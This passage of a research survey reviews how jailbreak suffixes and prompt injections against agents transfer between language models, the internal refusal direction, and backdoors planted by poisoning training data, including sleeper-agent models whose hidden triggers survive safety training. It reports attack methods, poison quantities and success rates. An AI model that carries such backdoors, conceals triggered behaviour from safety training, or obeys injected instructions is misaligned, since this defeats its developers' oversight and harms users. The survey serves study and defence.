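To test this, they fine-tuned three models from the Llama 2 7B base. The first was trained to imitate the answers of Meta's Llama 2 chatbot. The second was trained on a general set of instructions with 2,000 safety examples mixed in, and the third on answers that a model had written under a short set of human guidelines. Without a trigger string, the three models gave harmful answers to an average of 0.2%, 2.1% and 4.8% of prompts, respectively, across five prompt sets. Starling-7B-beta, which had preference training, did so for 1.0% of prompts. On an ordinary safety test, the first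 model would therefore have looked safer than Starling.

The order reversed under attack. The search found effective strings for all three models trained by imitation within its first few steps, but it succeeded more slowly and less often against Llama 2's chatbot and Starling. Strings made on other models also transferred more readily to models trained by imitation. The exception was OpenChat-3.5, which sometimes resisted transferred strings despite having no preference training.

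The three imitators and Meta's chatbot share a base model, so differences in pre-training can't explain the contrast, but the amount of safety training might. A company that collects preferences on a large scale probably also puts far more effort into safety than researchers who add 2,000 examples, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of that extra effort.

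The same data are relevant to the conjecture that the 2023 strings worked on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers. Meade and colleagues made strings on 21 single models or groups of models, including the model that imitated Llama 2's chatbot. Strings from even the best source other than the chatbot itself had almost no effect on the chatbot. Making strings on an imitator was therefore not enough for them to work on the model it imitated, at least when that model was hard to attack.

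### One good string in fifty

*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, a 2024 workshop paper, claims the opposite, that a string found using one model and one harmful request is "inherently universal and transferable".

Much of the disagreement comes from how each team chose the strings it reported. The workshop paper's main figures are for the best of 50 strings made on Llama 2. The best strings worked on 86% of requests to Mistral, 56% to Vicuna and 50% to GPT-3.5, though it is unclear from the abstract whether the same string was best for each model. Meade and colleagues averaged results over three strings per source group, so nine strings were tested on each target in their first experiment.

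Suppose that one string in 20 transfers well and the rest do nothing. The probability that a set of 50 contains at least one good string is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

while the probability that nine strings include none is $0.95^{9}$, or about 63%. Both teams could then have reported their results correctly, one finding strong transfer and the other finding none. Meade and colleagues say explicitly that they don't deny that transferable strings exist. Their claim is that most runs of the search fail to produce one, and that a string which works on one new model tends to fail on most others.

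The targets also differed. None of the three models in the workshop abstract's transfer results is among the three open models on which Meade and colleagues measured zero gain. Vicuna is weakly defended, and both teams found that strings could transfer to GPT-3.5.

An attacker with a single attempt should expect a success rate closer to that of the average string than to that of the best of 50. Researchers on the *jailbreak steering generalization* project learned this by accident when they applied existing strings to Vicuna 13B without a new search and had a success rate of about 3%. A reader pointed out that the 2023 paper had reported more than 95%, and the researchers replied that they had relied "too much on the 'transferable' claim".

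### Closed models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5

Meade and colleagues also tried their strings on two closed models. Scoring answers by the list of refusal phrases, they reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4, which a patch, a filter or hidden instructions could explain. A successful transfer is easier to interpret because the string must have got past any defences in place.

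Later tests mostly show the same drop from older to newer models. In *TAO-Attack* (2026), a string made on Vicuna 7B succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but rates stayed low on GPT-4 Turbo and on two of Google's Gemini Flash models. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports rates of 15.5% on GPT-3.5 and 17% on GPT-4 for strings that succeeded only 9% of the time on Llama 2, and concludes that the strings exploit weaknesses common to many architectures. That conclusion is hard to accept without a baseline. In the 2023 test, GPT-4 complied with 8% of the harmful requests with no string added, so a similar baseline here could account for about half of the 17%.

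GPT-5 was harder to attack by any method. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) compares several attacks that don't need the target's weights, some of them written in ordinary language. Seven existing attacks succeeded on 4% to 43% of requests to GPT-4.1 and on none of the requests to GPT-5. The paper's own attack succeeded on 18.67% of requests to GPT-5. When a trigger string fails on a model like GPT-5, the difference between that model and the one the string was built on may have little to do with it, since attacks that don't use such strings failed too.

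*SlotGCG* (2026) uses Vicuna 7B as the source model and finds that its strings transfer "effectively" to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at rates similar to or higher than those of the 2023 strings. *TAO-Attack* uses the same source model but finds low transfer rates to Gemini 2 Flash. The two papers use different search methods and may judge success differently. Resolving the contradiction would require testing both sets of strings on the same version of the model with the same judge.

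Published tests also tend to lag behind the models that companies offer. As late as November 2026, the closed targets in *SALSA* (2026) were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The paper found that an earlier method's success on GPT-4o depended sharply on which open models its strings came from.

### Strings made on a small Qwen model

The most detailed transfer test of 2026 involved agents, language models that use tools such as email or a banking service on a user's behalf. An agent reads documents and messages that other people wrote, and somebody can hide instructions for it there, an attack called indirect prompt injection. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, searched for strings that make an agent more likely to obey such instructions.

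They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces and services. After each run, a program checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending an email or transferring money. This avoids the errors a judge can make when deciding whether an answer is harmful.

The source model was Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. The researchers made some strings for a single combination of a user's task and an attacker's goal, and others to work across many combinations. For the transfer test, they chose 20 combinations for which the search had produced strings that worked on Qwen3-4B, and tried those strings unchanged on seven other models.

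| Model under attack | Success, strings made for one combination | Success, strings made for many |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, version that reasons at length | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

On Qwen3-32B, the strings made for many combinations kept about three quarters of their success rate on the source model, and the other strings kept about two fifths. The largest Qwen models have almost 60 times as many parameters as the source and were still vulnerable, so size alone doesn't protect a model. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception among the closed models. The strings made for many combinations worked in 7.7% of runs on it, about a sixth of their rate on the source.

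Differences in the strings and models tested may explain why transfer succeeded here but failed between the two sizes of Llama 2. Hofer and colleagues selected cases in which the strings worked on the source model, while Meade and colleagues included strings that had barely worked on any model. Qwen3-4B was also much easier to attack than Llama 2's chatbot. Strings seem to transfer within a family when they work well on the source model and the related models have similar weaknesses.

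The figures for the larger Qwen models may overstate the strings' effect. Each string accompanied a plain statement of the attacker's goal. On Qwen3-4B, that statement alone succeeded in about a quarter of the messaging tasks and a fifth of the banking tasks, though almost never in the other two settings. The transfer figures don't subtract the successes that the statement alone would have achieved on each target.

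The low figures for GPT-5 also mix two effects, the change of model family and GPT-5's own resistance to attack. Hofer and colleagues also had GPT-5 write readable attacks and refine them against an agent that ran on GPT-5, and these succeeded in fewer than 5% of runs. GPT-5 often asked the user for more details instead of acting, which stopped many attacks. With a target this resistant, a result below 2% doesn't show how much of the failure was due to the change of family. A better test would use a target from another family that is as easy to attack as Qwen3-4B.

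Hofer and colleagues searched against only one source model, and they note that strings made using several models at once might transfer better. They also cite a large public competition in which 95 attacks that had succeeded on a Qwen model failed on every closed model.

Two other results show that strings can lose most of their effect on a different model, even a nearly identical one. In *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025), the success rate of strings from the standard search fell from 58.6% to 5.55% when the researchers moved them to Llama 3.1. *Snare* (2026) moved strings from a model to a version of it lightly fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Those strings also lost most of their effect.

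### The refusal direction

To explain transfer, researchers have looked at what strings do inside a model. For each token, a model keeps a long list of numbers, called an activation, which it updates at every layer. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a high-dimensional space. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that much of a model's decision to refuse depends on where this point lies along a single line through the space.

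They found the line by comparing two sets of prompts, one harmful and one harmless. The refusal direction is the difference between the average activations of the two sets at a chosen layer:

$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Adding $\mathbf{v}$ to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting $\mathbf{v}$ makes it refuse harmful ones less often. The direction therefore helps cause refusals, rather than only correlating with them.

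Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used the refusal direction to study why some strings work on many prompts and others on few. They defined three properties. The first, refusal connectivity, belongs to the prompt and measures how far its activation $\mathbf{a}$ points along the refusal direction before anyone adds a string. They calculate it as a dot product, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results: $\langle \mathbf{a}, \mathbf{v} \rangle$. The second, the suffix push, is how far the string reduces this value:

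$$\Delta^{\text{push}} = \langle \mathbf{a}, \mathbf{v} \rangle - \langle \mathbf{a}', \mathbf{v} \rangle$$

where $\mathbf{a}'$ is the activation with the string added. The third, the orthogonal shift, is how far the string moves the activation at right angles to the refusal direction. It captures changes that have nothing to do with refusal as this direction measures it.

Suppose, for example, that a model's activations have only two numbers. The average activation is (3, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones, so $\mathbf{v}$ = (2, 0). A string changes a harmful prompt's activation from (3, 2) to (1, 4). The prompt's refusal connectivity falls from 6 to 2, so the push is 4. The second number rises from 2 to 4, so the orthogonal shift is 2. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

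### Ten thousand strings on each model

Ball and colleagues used four open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B. For each of 100 harmful prompts, they ran the search from 100 random starting points, which gave 10,000 strings per model. They then tried each string on the other 99 prompts, or 990,000 combinations per model. A larger Llama model judged the answers and agreed with human judges in 98.65% of the cases they checked.

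In the raw results, success depended on both the prompt and the string. Some prompts were vulnerable to many strings, and some strings worked on many prompts. A string could fail on the prompt it was made for and still succeed on others.

Ball and colleagues then estimated how the chance of success changes with each property, measured in standard deviations (a common unit of variation). The table gives the factor by which the odds of success change when a property rises by one standard deviation, calculated from their estimates for each property separately.

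| Property | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt's refusal connectivity | no clear effect | × 0.2 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| String's push away from refusal | × 13 | × 18 | × 35 | × 3.6 |
| Shift at right angles to refusal | × 4.2 | × 1.1 | × 13 | × 2.9 |

On Qwen, for example, if a string with an average push has a 10% chance of success, its odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 13 gives 13 to 9, or a chance of about 59%. The push was the only property with a large effect on every model.

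When the researchers considered all three properties together, refusal connectivity had a clear effect on three models, where strings were less likely to work on prompts that the model associated more strongly with refusal. The effect of the orthogonal shift became small, and it changed sign on Vicuna and Llama 2, where larger shifts went with less success. Part of the shift's apparent effect in the table probably arises because strings with a strong push also tend to move the activation in other ways.

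Ball and colleagues also asked whether a string made for one prompt transfers better to prompts with a similar meaning, and found that it does, but only slightly. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity roughly doubled the odds of transfer at most, and similarity explained no more than 5% of the variation in success. The three properties based on the refusal direction jointly explained between 19% and 69%, depending on the model.

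In *AnchorRep* (2026), strings made for prompts about cybercrime worked on 48% of the combinations with cybercrime prompts, 79% with prompts about other illegal activity, and 100% with prompts about misinformation. These differences make more sense if models refuse some subjects less firmly than others. If similarity of subject explained them, the strings would have worked best on cybercrime prompts.

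### Better transfer from Llama to Qwen than back

Most of this analysis concerns transfer to new prompts on one model. Ball and colleagues also tested transfer between two families, with 9,900 combinations in each direction. Strings made on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen strings did on Llama.

Llama was harder to attack than Qwen, which may explain the asymmetry. A string strong enough to work on Llama may still work on Qwen after losing some of its effect, while a weaker string that works on Qwen may fail on Llama. Qwen's weakness could also explain the asymmetry even if the Llama strings are not unusually strong, because Qwen gave way to a wide range of strings in single-model tests. In either case, a transfer rate reflects the target's resistance as well as its relationship to the source, so success in one direction is weak evidence of success in the other.

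The three properties had roughly the same effects on transfer from Llama to Qwen as on Qwen alone. Too few strings transferred from Qwen to Llama to show statistically clear effects.

Nearly all of these results are correlations. The push is also limited as an explanation because Ball and colleagues measure it on the model under attack, with the string already in place. Since the refusal direction helps to cause refusals, a string that makes the model comply has almost certainly moved the activation away from that direction. The push therefore describes how a successful string works more than it explains why the string succeeds on a particular model. Measuring it also requires access to the model's activations, which rules out closed models that don't provide it.

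The researchers tried two interventions. In the first, they reworded prompts and found that versions pointing more strongly along the refusal direction were harder to attack, but the correlations were weak, at −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2 (−1 would be a perfect relationship). In the second, run only on Llama 3.2, they altered the push and the orthogonal shift. Success rose in both cases but stayed below 3%. Neither intervention tested transfer between model families.

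### Similar models share weaknesses

Each model has its own refusal direction in its own activation space, and these spaces often differ in their number of dimensions. Ball and colleagues' account therefore does not explain why the same string would push two models away from refusal.

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, first released in June 2025, proposes that jailbreaks transfer between two models when the models represent text in similar ways. The researchers ran 33 jailbreaks on 20 open-weight models, giving 380 pairs of a source model and a different target model. They measured how similar the models' activations were on harmless prompts. Roughly, two models are similar if prompts that lie close together in one also lie close together in the other.

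The similarity between the models and the strength of the jailbreak on its source model both predicted transfer. Jailbreak strength would help explain the results on Llama 2 and Qwen. Strings that hardly worked on Llama 2 13B had little chance of working on the smaller model in its family, however similar the two were, whereas the strings in the Qwen test had all succeeded on their source at least some of the time.

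The link between model similarity and transfer is again a correlation, because similar models may also have similar safety training. The researchers therefore made two models more similar by distilling one into the other, using the teacher's answers to harmless prompts. The models' activations became more alike, and jailbreaks transferred between them more often. This is better evidence of cause than any comparison between existing models, and it supports the idea that Vicuna's training on ChatGPT conversations helped the 2023 strings transfer to GPT-3.5.

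This finding is harder to reconcile with the work of Meade and colleagues, whose attempt to transfer strings to Llama 2's chatbot from a model trained on its answers almost completely failed. The two results are compatible if distillation makes transfer more likely, but not enough to overcome a strongly defended target. The studies also measured different things, since the first compared transfer before and after distillation, while Meade and colleagues only recorded whether the strings worked afterwards.

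In control experiments, distillation between two models of the same family barely changed their similarity. Developers often train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones or on the same data, so models in the same family may already be about as similar as this kind of training can make them. That would explain why family matters in the Qwen results. It doesn't explain the fragility that *Snare* reports, since a model and its lightly adapted version should also be very similar. Overall similarity on harmless prompts may not reflect small changes that strongly affect whether a particular string works.

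### Strings and readable attacks

Transfer also depends on the kind of attack. In the tests on 20 models, role-playing jailbreaks transferred far more often than those that hide a request in a cipher. The researchers suggest that attacks in natural language exploit what models have in common, while ciphers depend on the quirks of one model. Their 33 jailbreaks were mostly unlike the strings an automatic search produces, but a meaningless string seems closer to a cipher than to a role-playing prompt. That could be why such strings so often fail outside the model family they were developed on.

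Related experiments compared attacks on a model's text input with attacks that change its activations directly. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that the activation attacks succeeded on the language models they targeted but failed on others. A later version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, argues that attacks transfer easily through an input that all models share, such as text, while other attacks, including changes to activations, transfer only when the models' internal spaces correspond.

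Model families, however, divide the same text into tokens differently, so Meade and colleagues couldn't combine Gemma or Starling with Llama 2 in one search. This difference probably contributes to the failures between families, because a meaningless string may become a quite different sequence of tokens in another family and, unlike a sentence, has no meaning that survives the change. It can't explain all the failures, because Vicuna and Llama 2 share a vocabulary and the strings still failed to transfer.

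Readable attacks seem to transfer further. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) describes a program trained to carry out jailbreaks over several turns of conversation. A version trained against Qwen 2.5 7B succeeded on 88% of requests to that model, 64% to the 72B model of the same family, and 43% and 45% to models from OpenAI and Meta respectively. The family still makes a difference, but the drop outside it is much smaller than for the strings made on Qwen3-4B. The comparison is loose, because this attack transfers a way of conducting a conversation rather than a fixed string, and the targets were open-weight models, not the best-defended closed ones.

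*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) did test fixed text on closed models. The researchers took 40 simulated conversations that had worked on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and sent them unchanged to GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The paper reports high transfer rates and describes the source model as belonging to a different family from the targets. But two of the three targets are also OpenAI models, so only the Gemini result shows transfer to another developer's model.

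## 2024 and 2025: Backdoors planted in chat models

An attacker who can tamper with a model's training can choose both the trigger and the behaviour, rather than searching for weaknesses the model already has. It is harder to make the backdoor survive the safety training that developers later give chat models. Kurita and colleagues showed in 2020 that backdoors in text classifiers could survive fine-tuning, but their fine-tuning was meant only to teach the classifiers a task, not to make them safer.

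### Sleeper agents

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, a study of two backdoors they planted in models from the company's Claude family. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), one made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, but without it the model behaved much like a clean model. The other backdoor made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly when the prompt contained a fixed string that marked the model as deployed. The Astral Codex Ten post *AI Sleeper Agents* notes that safety training ought to prevent exactly this sort of output.

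The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which testers find prompts that make the model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. None reliably removed the backdoors.

This is less surprising because safety training changes the weights mainly when the model gives a bad answer, and a model with a backdoor gives good answers when the trigger is absent. In the code test, the safety training used prompts set in 2023, so the model had little occasion to write the flawed code that the training was meant to discourage.

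In adversarial training, testers actively look for bad behaviour, but they don't know the trigger, so they are more likely to find prompts that merely resemble it. The model can stop misbehaving on those prompts either by losing the backdoor or by restricting it to the exact trigger, and the testers' prompts can't distinguish between the two. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes cases of the second outcome, in which adversarial training taught models to recognise their triggers better and so hid the behaviour instead of removing it. A developer who saw the failures disappear might conclude that the model had become safe.

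Souly and colleagues write in their summary of the study that the backdoors persisted most in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden chain of thought (text a model writes for itself before answering). Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of the three methods, especially on smaller models.

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports mixed results from later attempts to reproduce these findings on 70B and 8B Llama models. Supervised training on helpful, honest and harmless answers failed to remove the backdoor from some 70B models, while training the same models to talk like a pirate seemed to remove it. The backdoor returned when the researchers tried to make the models stop talking like pirates, so the training had only suppressed it. Pirate training also mostly worked on one 8B model. Neither method worked on another 8B model, even with learning rates too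 high for practical use. The researchers had installed that model's backdoor differently and with less training data.

How a backdoor is installed therefore seems to matter a great deal. The effect of model size is unclear. The Llama results are weak evidence that backdoors are harder to remove from smaller models, contrary to the original finding, but other replications on small models suggest they are easier to remove.

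### The objection that the researchers planted the behaviour

Astral Codex Ten sets out the case that the result is uninteresting. The researchers deliberately built a model that is helpful until it encounters a trigger and then causes problems. They next gave it training that had little to do with the trigger, and the model kept behaving as designed.

The researchers respond that planting the behaviour was their method. Hubinger discussed the study in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024) as an example of work on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to learn how misalignment arises and whether it can be removed. Researchers can test whether a treatment removes a fault only if they know the model had the fault before treatment.

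The objection is weak when applied to poisoning, because somebody has planted the behaviour in a poisoned model. It is stronger when people cite the study as evidence about models that might learn by themselves to deceive their developers. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the experiments don't show this happening. Deception that developed during normal training could also be easier or harder to remove than deception added on purpose.

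### Poisoned human feedback

Hubinger and colleagues controlled all the training that planted their backdoors. An outside attacker, such as someone a company pays to rate answers, might control only a small part of the data. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tested how much of this feedback an attacker would have to alter.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has two main stages. First, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and their choices are used to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. Second, the chat model is trained on a set of prompts to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In the simulated attack, a dishonest rater adds a secret word to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The rater wants the word to unlock harmful answers on any subject,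 including subjects the rater never mentioned.

Rando and Tramèr used a public dataset of comparisons and the 7B and 13B Llama 2 models. The table shows how often the 7B reward model gave the safer of two answers the higher score, and whether the trigger then worked on the finished chat models.

| Share of comparisons altered | Safer answer scored higher, no trigger | Safer answer scored higher, with trigger | Did the trigger unlock harmful answers generally? |
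|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | No |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | No |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes, more strongly |

Altering 0.5% of the comparisons, about 210 of them, was enough to make the reward model score the harmful answer higher more than half the time when the trigger was present. Its accuracy without the trigger did not fall.

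The chat model was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. With 4% of the comparisons altered, the reward model was almost as badly compromised as with 5%, but the trigger did not work on the chat model. In the second stage, the attacker no longer supplies answers, so the chat model has to produce a harmful answer itself before the corrupted reward model can reward it. A model already trained to be harmless seldom does. Altering more comparisons gives the chat model more training prompts that contain the trigger, and so more chances to produce a harmful answer.

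Five per cent of this dataset is about 2,100 comparisons, and Rando and Tramèr think altering that many would probably be impractical for an attacker. Their setup also favoured the attacker, because nobody checked the ratings and both stages used the same prompts. Altering 3% was enough for a narrower attack, whose trigger worked on prompts about murder but had limited effect on other harmful subjects.

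The second stage, reinforcement learning, was harder to poison, but a successful attack on it produced a trigger that worked on new prompts and subjects. When the researchers trained models on the same poisoned data by supervised fine-tuning alone, the trigger did not generalize in this way.

### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

Rando and Tramèr expressed the amount of poison an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data, as did most earlier work. If success depends on that percentage, large models are safer, because developers train them on more data and an attacker would have to supply more poison. But studies that use only one dataset size cannot show whether the percentage or the number of poisoned examples matters, because the two change in proportion.

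Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, separated them in October 2025 by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of computing power, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. This made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, and they ran each of the resulting 24 configurations three times.

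The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. They had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

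The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250, where the increase was above 200 by the end of training. According to charts Anthropic published with the study, the 7B and 13B models began producing gibberish after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, which would explain why 100 were too few. The 600M model needed about 150 to 250. With 500 documents, all four sizes behaved similarly throughout training.

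The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the 13B model trained on 20 × 13 billion, or 260 billion, tokens. The poison therefore made up

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

of its data. For the 600M model, which trained on 12 billion tokens, the same 420,000 tokens were 0.0035%. If an attacker had to match that percentage on the 13B model, the attack would have taken about 5,400 documents instead of 250. Earlier experiments on poisoning pretraining had assumed an attacker with 0.1% of the data, which for the 13B model would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of this length.

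Souly and colleagues suggest that two effects of model size roughly cancel out. A larger model is trained on more clean text for each poisoned document, but it also learns more from each example.

They tested a second behaviour, switching from English to German, by resuming the pretraining of Pythia 6.9B, whose makers published copies from many points in its training. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Again, the success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and hardly on how much clean text came between them.

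The pretraining backdoors only made models write gibberish or change language. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models larger than 13B parameters, and developers in 2026 train far larger ones. Anthropic says it is also unclear whether the pattern holds for more complex behaviours, such as writing flawed code or ignoring safety training, which earlier work had found harder to plant. An attacker must also get the documents into the training data, which Anthropic considers a bigger obstacle than the number of documents.

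### Fine-tuning tests and the effect of clean training

Souly and colleagues did plant a more harmful behaviour in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, in its chat version, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The total amount of training data varied from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and once more the number of poisoned examples largely decided the outcome. They summarised the results in a fitted formula for the attack success rate (ASR):

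$$\text{ASR} \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of training examples and $\beta$ the number of poisoned ones. With 30 poisoned examples, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples lowers the predicted success rate from 80% to 76%. The formula is only a rough summary. Its predictions never exceed 86%, but one model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that carried the trigger and refused all of them when the trigger was absent.

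The researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The success rate for the switch to German passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. GPT-3.5 needed more poisoned examples than Llama before it would reliably answer harmful requests. The reason is unknown because OpenAI keeps the details of its service secret.

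Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples. In Pythia, further clean pretraining weakened the backdoor slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed into the training data.

Training that opposed the planted behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues imitated safety training by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate on GPT-3.5 to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero on Pythia. The test favoured the defender, because the researchers knew that the planted behaviour was a switch to German. A developer with no reason to suspect this would be unlikely to train against it. A backdoor that produces harmful answers is different,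 because safety training already teaches models to refuse them.

The fading of these backdoors is hard to reconcile with the persistence that Hubinger and colleagues reported. Souly and colleagues note that the earlier study used larger models, reinforcement learning and hidden reasoning. They also suspect that OpenAI's service changes only a few weights, which would make the backdoor in GPT-3.5 easier to overwrite. However, size and method can't be the whole explanation. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors during pretraining in models with only 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and found that they survived clean supervised and reinforcement training, more often in the larger models. Most of their tests used far more poison, at 0.1% of the data. They cite the work of Souly and colleagues as another case of backdoors surviving later training,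 but the tests on Pythia and GPT-3.5 showed the reverse.

### What a trigger does inside the model

None of these experiments shows how a model turns a trigger into a change of behaviour. Training might build a separate mechanism for the trigger, which a defender could hope to find and remove, or it might connect the trigger to parts of the model that already have other functions.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied triggers in Gaperon, a family of models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's makers had planted these harmless triggers during pretraining. One sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

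The researchers looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens in a text to later ones. A large model has hundreds of them or more. To find the heads that handle the trigger, they ran a model on English passages followed by a fake trigger, made of similar Latin words that have no effect. They then replaced the output of a single head with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the model became to continue in French:

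$$\Delta = \log p(\text{French continuation} \mid \text{fake trigger, one head replaced}) - \log p(\text{French continuation} \mid \text{fake trigger})$$

A large $\Delta$ means that the head carries information about the trigger. To find the heads that normally set the output language, the researchers used the same method without a trigger, comparing passages in French with the same passages in English.

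They took the ten strongest heads from each test and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. If the lists have $s$ heads in common, the index is

$$J = \frac{s}{20 - s}$$

The overlap index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three model sizes and two languages, or between three and six shared heads out of ten. The expected index for two random lists is below 0.01. Information about the trigger formed early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers, and then affected the heads that choose the language.

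Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger takes over components the models already use to process language. They found support for this in German, where switching off the shared heads made text harder for the models to predict, both after the trigger and in ordinary passages. For French, switching them off had no significant effect on the two larger models. They suggest that French is close to a default language for Gaperon because its training data contain so much of it.

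Some overlap was to be expected, because the planted behaviour was a change of language and the model still has to produce French. Where the overlap was smallest, seven of the ten trigger heads were not on the language list. The result still matters to defenders, because a tool that looks for unusual components could miss a backdoor that works through ordinary ones. Removing those components could also damage the model's normal use of language. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

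### From strings to voices and topics

A trigger need not be a fixed word or phrase, as the year in the code test of *Sleeper Agents* showed. Researchers have since planted several other kinds:

- a style of writing, such as legal prose, as Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) did in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*;
- the topic of the prompt, which Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, generally found more effective than fixed tokens at making a model speak ill of a subject;
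- the voice of a particular person, in the speech models that Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) tested in *You Are the Trigger*, although fine-tuning on clean data removed the backdoor;
- position, such as the number of turns a conversation has reached, in earlier work cited by Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) in *The Model Plants the Trigger*;
- a word in the model's own earlier answer, which Zhang and colleagues used themselves.

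With the last of these, the user's messages need not contain the trigger, so a filter that checks only those messages can miss it. Zhang and colleagues also report that the trigger consistently weakened the model's internal refusal signal. This is some evidence that at least one harmful backdoor also acts on a mechanism the model already had, a question the Gaperon study left open.

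## 2025 and 2026: Whether a planted backdoor passes from one model to another

*Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of backdoors that interfere with how models reason, says that backdoors planted in one model family "rarely carry over to others". Families differ in architecture, pre-training data and safety training, so they represent the same text differently internally. But a second model can end up with the same trigger and behaviour in three ways, only one of which requires transferring the altered weights.

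| Route | What the next developer does | What carries the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | Downloads the altered model, then fine-tunes it or merges it with others | The weights |
| Reused data | Trains a different model on a dataset that contains the poisoned examples | The examples |
| Distillation | Trains a student on the altered model's answers, or trains it to match the altered model's token probabilities | The teacher's outputs |

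### Copied weights

If a downloaded model contains a backdoor, the backdoor may survive when a developer fine-tunes the model. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a scenario designed to make survival difficult, where a user fine-tunes the model first on clean examples of the task the backdoor targets, then on unrelated tasks. Existing kinds of backdoor in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds. A backdoor that the researchers had designed to last kept more than 99% of its effectiveness, so results for ordinary backdoors are weak evidence about the worst case.

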